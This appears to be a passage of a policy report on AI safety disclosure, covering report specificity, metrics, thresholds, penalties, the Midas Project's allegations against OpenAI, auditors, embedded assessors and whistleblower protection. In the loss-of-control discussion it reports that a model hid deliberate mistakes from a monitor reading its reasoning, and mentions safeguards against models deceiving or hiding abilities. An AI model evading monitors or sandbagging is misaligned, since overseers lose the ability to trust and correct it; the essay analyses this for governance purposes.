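The most relevant evidence on wording comes from company filings. Hope and colleagues measured how specific each company's risk warnings were by counting the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, then dividing the total by the number of words. One of their examples is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply", which contains two names in nine words. A sentence saying only that one of the company's regions relied on one supplier would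 have scored zero.

The researchers then looked at the three days around each annual filing. After allowing for many other differences between companies, they found that share prices moved more, up or down, when the warnings were more specific. Trading volume also reacted more strongly. This is close to measuring informativeness by how far readers change their beliefs, though these readers were also risking money.

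The researchers checked whether the companies with more specific warnings were simply ones whose filings had always moved the market. They compared specificity scores from 2006 filings with the market's reaction to the same companies' filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the risk section, and found no relationship. They also studied analysts at the bank Morgan Stanley, who had to estimate a good and a bad outcome for each share. A wider gap between the two estimates went with larger surprises in the share price over the next year, but only for companies with more specific warnings, which suggests that the analysts needed the detail to judge risk well.

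Two of their other results are less encouraging for AI. Companies with more to lose from revealing secrets wrote less specific warnings, and the market reacted to specificity only among companies with less to lose. Frontier developers have much to hide from rivals. The measure would also make a poor rule, because Corbel could raise its score by mentioning the date and city of every meeting.

Some other research suggests that mandatory warnings are more informative than their reputation implies. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) found that companies facing greater risk disclosed more risk factors and wrote more about the kinds of risk they actually faced. But companies can be selective about what they describe specifically. In the experiments reported in *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor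 Judgments*, people became more willing to invest when a company was specific about the causes of a risk, and less willing when it was specific about the consequences. A company that knew this might describe in detail how a jailbreak could happen, but say only that the result could be "adverse". A rule that requires specific wording should therefore require it for both causes and consequences.

### Fixed metrics

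The simplest way to make reports comparable is to require the same measurements from every developer. If each had to report how many testers got past its pathogen filter within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, none could choose the figure that made it look best, and customers could compare models directly.

But standard measurements require standard methods. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objected in June 2026 to OpenAI's proposal for a federal law that includes comparable transparency reports, saying that the necessary metrics don't exist yet and that experts haven't agreed how to evaluate loss of control or even cyber and weapons capabilities. Agreeing on definitions can also take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

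A fixed test also becomes less informative as companies learn to pass it. Suppose the test that only 20% of dangerous models passed becomes mandatory, and developers start training their models on similar questions. If 80% of dangerous models then pass, a pass lowers the risk from 10% to only 9%. The table of results would look as precise as before but would be little more informative than the stock assurance.

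Regulators can avoid much of this by standardizing how companies report a test instead of the test itself. Companies could report every result with the number of attempts, the hours spent on elicitation, how they treated refusals, a 95% range and a human comparison. These items stay useful when the questions change. When a company replaces a test, it should run the old and new versions once on the same model so that readers can connect the two series of results. An outside body could also keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, although readers would then have to trust that body.

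### Thresholds declared in advance

A test result is more informative when the company announced its threshold before testing, because the company could have failed. Few companies do this in a form that outsiders can check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safety frameworks typically don't use explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

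Corbel should declare its tests as well as its thresholds in advance. Otherwise, it could run 20 tests and count only the best three. It also needs to publish the declaration, with a date, before testing starts. California gives companies 30 days to publish framework changes, so without a published declaration Corbel could loosen a threshold after seeing the score.

An early declaration doesn't stop Corbel from choosing a very lenient threshold, but outsiders can at least criticise the threshold before the model comes out. A more practical problem is that tests are sometimes flawed. A company that discovers halfway through that a third of the answer key is wrong could report the result against the original threshold, explain the flaw, and then give the corrected result. Readers can then decide whether the correction was justified.

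### Explaining what has changed

Suppose Corbel's last report had results from 30 tests and its new one has results from 27. Most readers won't notice. A rule on changes would require Corbel to name the three tests it dropped, say why, and explain any large change in a score. This would also make it harder for Corbel to reuse text from the last report, because it would have to explain what had changed since then.

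Financial researchers have also looked for new information in the changes between reports, because an investor who has read last year's warnings will learn most from the new ones. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* (Lyle, Riedl and Siano, 2021) tracked the individual risks that companies added to or removed from their annual filings, and compared these changes with a measure of the market's uncertainty about each company.

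Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual increase in danger. If the success rate on a dangerous task started at 2% and grew by half with each release, it would reach about 15% after five releases, yet each report could describe the change as moderate. Corbel should also compare the new model with a fixed older model, such as the best one it was selling three years earlier.

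### Reasons in the company's own words

No list of measurements will include a danger that nobody has thought of. Grossman noted that broad disclosure duties seem useful when buyers have "no idea of what to ask", as with the many possible defects in a house. It is easier to make a seller who knows the cellar is damp say so than to ask him about every possible fault.

Free text can cover such problems, but it is also the easiest part of a report to fill with stock phrases. Better questions help. "Describe your approach to biological risk" invites a paragraph that any company could write. "What is the best evidence against your conclusion?" is much harder to answer without mentioning the model. Corbel might write:

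> The model solved none of our ten hardest virology tasks on its own, but it solved three when it could search the scientific literature. We still consider the risk acceptable because the model was as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, and the novices in our study could not tell which were right. If a later model makes clear to novices which of its answers are right, this argument will no longer hold.

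A rival couldn't reuse this by changing the names. A reader could also disagree with it, for instance by pointing out that a trained biologist might recognise the right answers.

Officials would have trouble comparing such answers across companies, and Corbel's lawyers would probably want to cut the second and third sentences. SB 53 is somewhat reassuring for them, because its ban on misleading statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest account of contrary evidence should be easier to defend under that exemption than a confident summary that omits it.

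### Separate versions for experts and the public

A biosecurity researcher may need 50 pages on how Corbel tested its model, while a clinic needs one page on when not to trust it. A single document will probably fail one of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had the same problem with their own article on disclosure law. They told readers which parts to skim and planned to move most of the legal citations online, because a full account would have burdened readers just as the laws do.

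Selective reporting does the most harm in the short version of a report. Milgrom's salesman reports his best facts when buyers can take in only a few, and a one-page summary has room for only a few. Rules should therefore decide what goes on that page. They could require the result closest to a threshold, the most serious known failure, and any test the model failed. Each statement should also cite the relevant passage in the full report, so that an expert can quickly check whether "performed well in all supported languages" leaves out a 60% success rate in Portuguese.

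Two versions take more work to write and can become inconsistent when a company updates only one. A small developer could reasonably write a single document with a good first page.

### How much detail to require

It makes sense to standardise only part of the report, because making companies comparable and getting them to explain their judgment require different rules. A short set of common items would let readers compare companies, and regulators could review those items every year. In the rest of the report, each company could explain its reasoning and what had changed. If companies learned to game one of the common measurements, these explanations might still reveal the problem, particularly if companies had to disclose evidence against their conclusions.

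Safety frameworks raise the same problem, because companies write them before they know what the next model can do. In their November 2026 Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say that early decisions, including how detailed frameworks should be, will shape California's management of AI risk for years. A framework can help people verify a company's claims only if it is detailed enough for someone to discover that the company has broken it. A promise to "assess biological risks carefully" would be too vague for anyone to show that Corbel had broken it, but if the framework promised to test whether novices could use a model to make a pathogen, someone could show that Corbel had released a model without that test.

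Too much detail in a framework also causes problems. A company that named 30 tests in its framework might have to keep running some that every model passes, or publish and justify a revision each time it replaced one. Corbel could use the framework for lasting commitments, such as who can stop a release and how much uncertainty it will accept, and list the current tests in a dated appendix that it publishes before testing begins.

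A minimum level of detail would also be fairer to careful companies. California could accuse Corbel of breaking any precise promise in its framework, while a rival with a vague framework takes on much less legal risk. If officials required the same precision from both, Corbel's checkable promises would no longer put it at a disadvantage.

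## Checking the reports and enforcing the duties

A precise promise matters only if someone can find out that the company has broken it and respond. Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53, and a nonprofit has made two public accusations that a company broke the law.

### Penalties

Under California law, the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or fails to follow its own framework. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can be up to $1 million per violation.

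The good-faith exemption covers misleading statements, but not failures to follow the framework. Suppose Corbel, the imaginary developer, promises that an outside firm will test every model before release. A manager wrongly but reasonably believes that the firm has finished, announces that Corbel has followed its framework, and releases the model. The exemption would probably cover the announcement, but Corbel would still have broken its framework by releasing the model before testing was finished.

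The penalty clause covers only large developers. A start-up with a frontier model must publish the seven basic items and report critical safety incidents, but the clause sets no penalty if it fails to do so. The penalty clause in the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) also covers only large developers.

Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to win over opponents, according to a California State Assembly analysis. That is very little for the largest companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If publishing an alarming test result would cost it $30 million in lost contracts, hiding the result would be cheaper even if the company were sure to be fined. The publicity might change that, since a court's finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk would be much harder to dismiss than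 a critic's accusation.

New York and Illinois allow penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's original limits were $10 million and $30 million. Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 a day for operating without its ownership statement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Private citizens can't sue under the Illinois Act.

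The EU's powers are much stronger. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the developer with $20 billion in revenue. The Commission can also fine a company for answering a formal request with incorrect or misleading information.

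General consumer law covers some of what the American AI laws miss. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company of almost any size for a deceptive claim that is likely to affect customers' choices. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for spotting AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it was 53% accurate on general text. Corbel's stated error rate on dosage tables would be a similar claim, because a hospital might buy the model because of it. But few customers choose a chatbot for its developer's plan for containing internal models, so the commission would struggle to act on a false statement about that plan.

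No authority appears to have penalised a frontier developer under the new AI laws by early December 2026. The AI Office had sent formal requests for information and questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents. The New York and Illinois acts don't take effect until January 2027. California's attorney general may be investigating privately. In February his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

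### The February allegation against OpenAI

The question to the attorney general's office came after the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without required safeguards. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets the company's danger thresholds. According to Nolan, the framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

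OpenAI replied that its critics had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently over long periods), and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. But OpenAI also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", and it spelled out the autonomy condition in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

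Even on OpenAI's reading, the company had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI has elsewhere treated a model as dangerous when it couldn't rule out a capability. If it had been equally cautious here, it would probably have applied the safeguards.

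The Midas Project has the better argument about the wording. If the condition mattered, OpenAI should have put it in the framework before releasing a model that depended on it. Still, the sentence is unclear, and a court could accept OpenAI's reading and find no violation. If the court rejected that reading, an honest mistake wouldn't excuse OpenAI, though it might reduce the fine.

### The September allegation

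In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under SB 53. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In September the Midas Project said that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing their risk tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied with the law, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

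In the framework, OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it defines no tiers for manipulation. This is a weaker commitment than the one Forlini describes, which is to give each model a tier from one to three in all four categories. The framework also says that the results of risk assessments go into a report on the model and that OpenAI publishes details in system cards, but OpenAI never explicitly promises to publish a tier.

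For two of the four categories, OpenAI published much the same information under another name.

| Category | Tiers in the May framework | Nearest published rating for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three | Critical, which closely matches Tier 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Three | High, which closely matches Tier 2 |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | None for the category as a whole |
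| Harmful manipulation | None | None |

Loss of control is therefore the strongest part of the complaint. In its framework, OpenAI states without the usual qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from this risk. Astra's system card includes tests of deception and sabotage, but readers have to work out what those tests imply. One sign of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra successfully hid deliberate mistakes from such a monitor when told to. This is some evidence for Tier 2, but the definition also requires a model to evade detection across a variety of tests and to have the abilities of a human expert on long projects. If OpenAI had published a tier, readers would know how it weighed this evidence.

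The Midas Project may have a better case under SB 53's rule on transparency reports than under the framework, because those reports must summarise the results of risk assessments. If OpenAI assigned Astra a tier for loss of control, that tier is surely a result, and leaving it out would be hard to justify. If OpenAI never assigned one, the question is whether assigning one was "appropriate and practicable". Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned a tier.

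The possible fine also depends on how a court counts violations. Three incomplete reports could count as three violations, with a fine of at most $3 million. If the court counted each missing tier separately, in the three categories that have them, there would be nine violations.

### Promising less

SB 53 holds companies to their own plans but "does not prescribe any particular standards" for those plans, as the California State Assembly put it. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less or writing its plan vaguely.

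OpenAI says its May framework is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and leaves practices that go further to its Preparedness Framework. A promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, such as the one in dispute in February, is arguably no longer part of the framework that SB 53 makes OpenAI follow. OpenAI still can't mislead people in either document about how it manages catastrophic risk, but the good-faith exemption applies to that ban. Moving a promise into the Preparedness Framework would therefore replace a strict duty with a more forgiving one.

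OpenAI had other reasons to write a separate document. The May framework serves both California and the EU, and the Preparedness Framework defines risk differently. OpenAI still publishes the Preparedness Framework.

Still, OpenAI would find it hard to violate much of its May framework. It writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which would be true even if it consulted none. Its most precise promises include reviewing the framework at least every 12 months and publishing material changes within 30 days, but SB 53 already requires both.

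Courts could discourage vague wording in safety frameworks by reading unclear terms against the company that wrote them, as they often do in contract disputes. Under that rule, OpenAI's statement that its wording was ambiguous would have hurt its case instead of helping it. But companies could respond by deleting the unclear promises. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

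### Auditors and assessors

Someone who could see OpenAI's internal assessments could easily settle the dispute over the company's tiers. Several new arrangements give outsiders something like this access, on very different terms.

| Check | Who pays | What the checker sees | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report |
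| Verification organisation under California's SB 813 | Usually the company it assesses | Whatever the two agree | No required report on the company |
| Registered auditor under California's AB 1405 | Usually the company that orders the audit | Whatever the two agree | No required report on the company |
| METR staff at Anthropic | No legal rule | Nearly what an employee sees | METR's reports, with narrow redactions |
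| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | No legal rule | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | The assessors' reports, possibly redacted or delayed |

The Illinois audit is the only audit a large developer can't refuse. The Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to state whether the company has substantially complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls. The company may require the auditor to work on its premises and forbid note-taking or copying. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted version. State officials also get a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees the unredacted material.

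An Illinois auditor could check whether OpenAI had assigned a tier but could say less about whether the tier was right, because the audit covers compliance, not the safety of the model. The audit is also slow. If Corbel releases a flawed report in February and the auditor starts work the following January, customers will have used the model for almost a year before the auditor can identify the problem.

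Another weakness is that Corbel chooses and pays its own auditor every year. Corbel can't tie the fee to the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. But an auditor that charges $2 million a year and hopes to stay for five years could still lose $10 million by annoying Corbel. A state could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors itself and charging developers for them.

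California's two laws, both signed in September 2026, create a market for outside checks but don't require anyone to use it. Under SB 813, a state agency designates *independent verification organisations* to assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly says that no developer has to hire one. These organisations must report yearly on their own methods, governance and funding, but they don't have to report what they found at the companies they assessed. A developer might still hire one because, if someone later sues over harm, a court may treat an audit under a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

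AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 2029 anyone selling the audits it covers must be registered. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows how legislators weakened the rules on independence. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version only bars them from negotiating for a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit. The auditor gives its report to the company, which may keep it private.

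In his September order, Governor Newsom moved the deadline for the SB 813 rules from January 2028 to May 2027, and the deadline for the AB 1405 register from 2029 to December 2027. In the same order, he asked experts whether large developers should have to host verification organisations in their own labs and have their frameworks and transparency reports independently verified.

Two companies have since voluntarily given outside assessors access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff members of the nonprofit evaluator METR would have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with Apollo Research, METR,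 Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors can see more than a visiting auditor, and they may notice things nobody thought to ask about. They can also publish while a model is still new. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank examiners have more power. A bank can't dismiss them, and a regulator can order the bank to change. An AI company that disliked its assessors' conclusions could presumably end the arrangement or narrow its scope, and the assessors' main protection is that people would notice.

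METR has not charged companies for its past evaluations, which removes one source of pressure. But an evaluator that depends on a company for access could still lose that access. Companies could reassure readers by publishing their agreements with evaluators, including the scope, who pays, the grounds for redaction and the longest delay the company can request. Otherwise, when an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, readers won't know whether it found nothing, wasn't allowed to look, or is still waiting to publish.

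### Employees who speak out

Employees may know about a problem before any auditor does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against a *covered employee* who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it.

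This protection is broader than the reporting duties in that it covers dangers from any of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those below the computing threshold. An employee could therefore warn officials about a model even if the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it.

The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A sales engineer at Corbel who happens to find falsified logs doesn't qualify, although California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports a violation. Late changes to the bill removed protection for contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised the law for narrowing eligibility in this way.

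The law also protects employees only when they report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. It doesn't mention journalists or outside evaluators, which could matter in the best-known dispute so far.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and that he was told the problem was how they had communicated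 with it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since the researchers may have raised real safety concerns and also shared something that company policy told them to keep private. Outsiders can't judge without seeing the messages and the policy. Safety researchers are the kind of staff SB 53 is most likely to cover. But if the dispute is only about what they told METR, the law's whistleblower section may not help them, because METR is not on the list of protected recipients.

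Embedded assessors make this gap more important, because they learn a good deal by talking to staff, and staff who fear for their jobs will say less. Lawmakers could protect employees who speak in good faith to an approved assessor, while letting companies require that details such as a working jailbreak go through secure channels. The public would still learn of most such warnings only through the assessors' reports. California exempts employees' reports to officials from public records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general will give the Legislature an anonymized yearly summary of them.

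### Should the state set the standards?

None of these checks fixes a weak framework, because auditors and employees can hold Corbel only to what it promised. In November 2026, a report by California's Government Operations Agency recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Four outside experts advised on the report, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

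A baseline would remove the advantage a company gets from promising less. It would also give auditors a common standard, so a clean audit would mean roughly the same thing at one company as at another.

Critics can fairly ask whether anyone knows enough to write the standard. At a July 2025 hearing on the auditor bill, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025). If a state required the wrong test, companies could spend months on it while a newer danger went unexamined. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have had a state commission set minimum and advanced safety standards, according to the California State Assembly. The version that passed instead lets each verification organisation propose its own metrics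 and methods.

The recommendation also covers all AI developers, while SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on large ones. The Legislature wrote in 2025 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies that are not at the frontier. A ten-person firm that adapts an existing model for dentists would gain little from testing whether it could help someone make nerve agents, and might not be able to afford the test.

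Another problem is that states can set different rules. So far, state laws on frontier models seem less fragmented than the "emerging patchwork" described in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to form a national standard in practice. But they are similar because legislators copied California's text, so a new Californian baseline would end that similarity unless New York and Illinois copied it too. A new baseline could also provoke a federal response. A White House executive order already seeks to limit state AI laws through lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

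These objections are much weaker against a standard for what a large developer must test for and report than against one for how safe a model must be. California could require a rating for each major risk, the evidence behind it, and the name of whoever checked it, without deciding what level of risk is acceptable. Companies would still set their own thresholds, so a reckless company could publish an alarming rating and release the model anyway. To prevent that, the state would need a limit on acceptable risk or the power to stop a release, along with its own experts who could defend its decisions in court.
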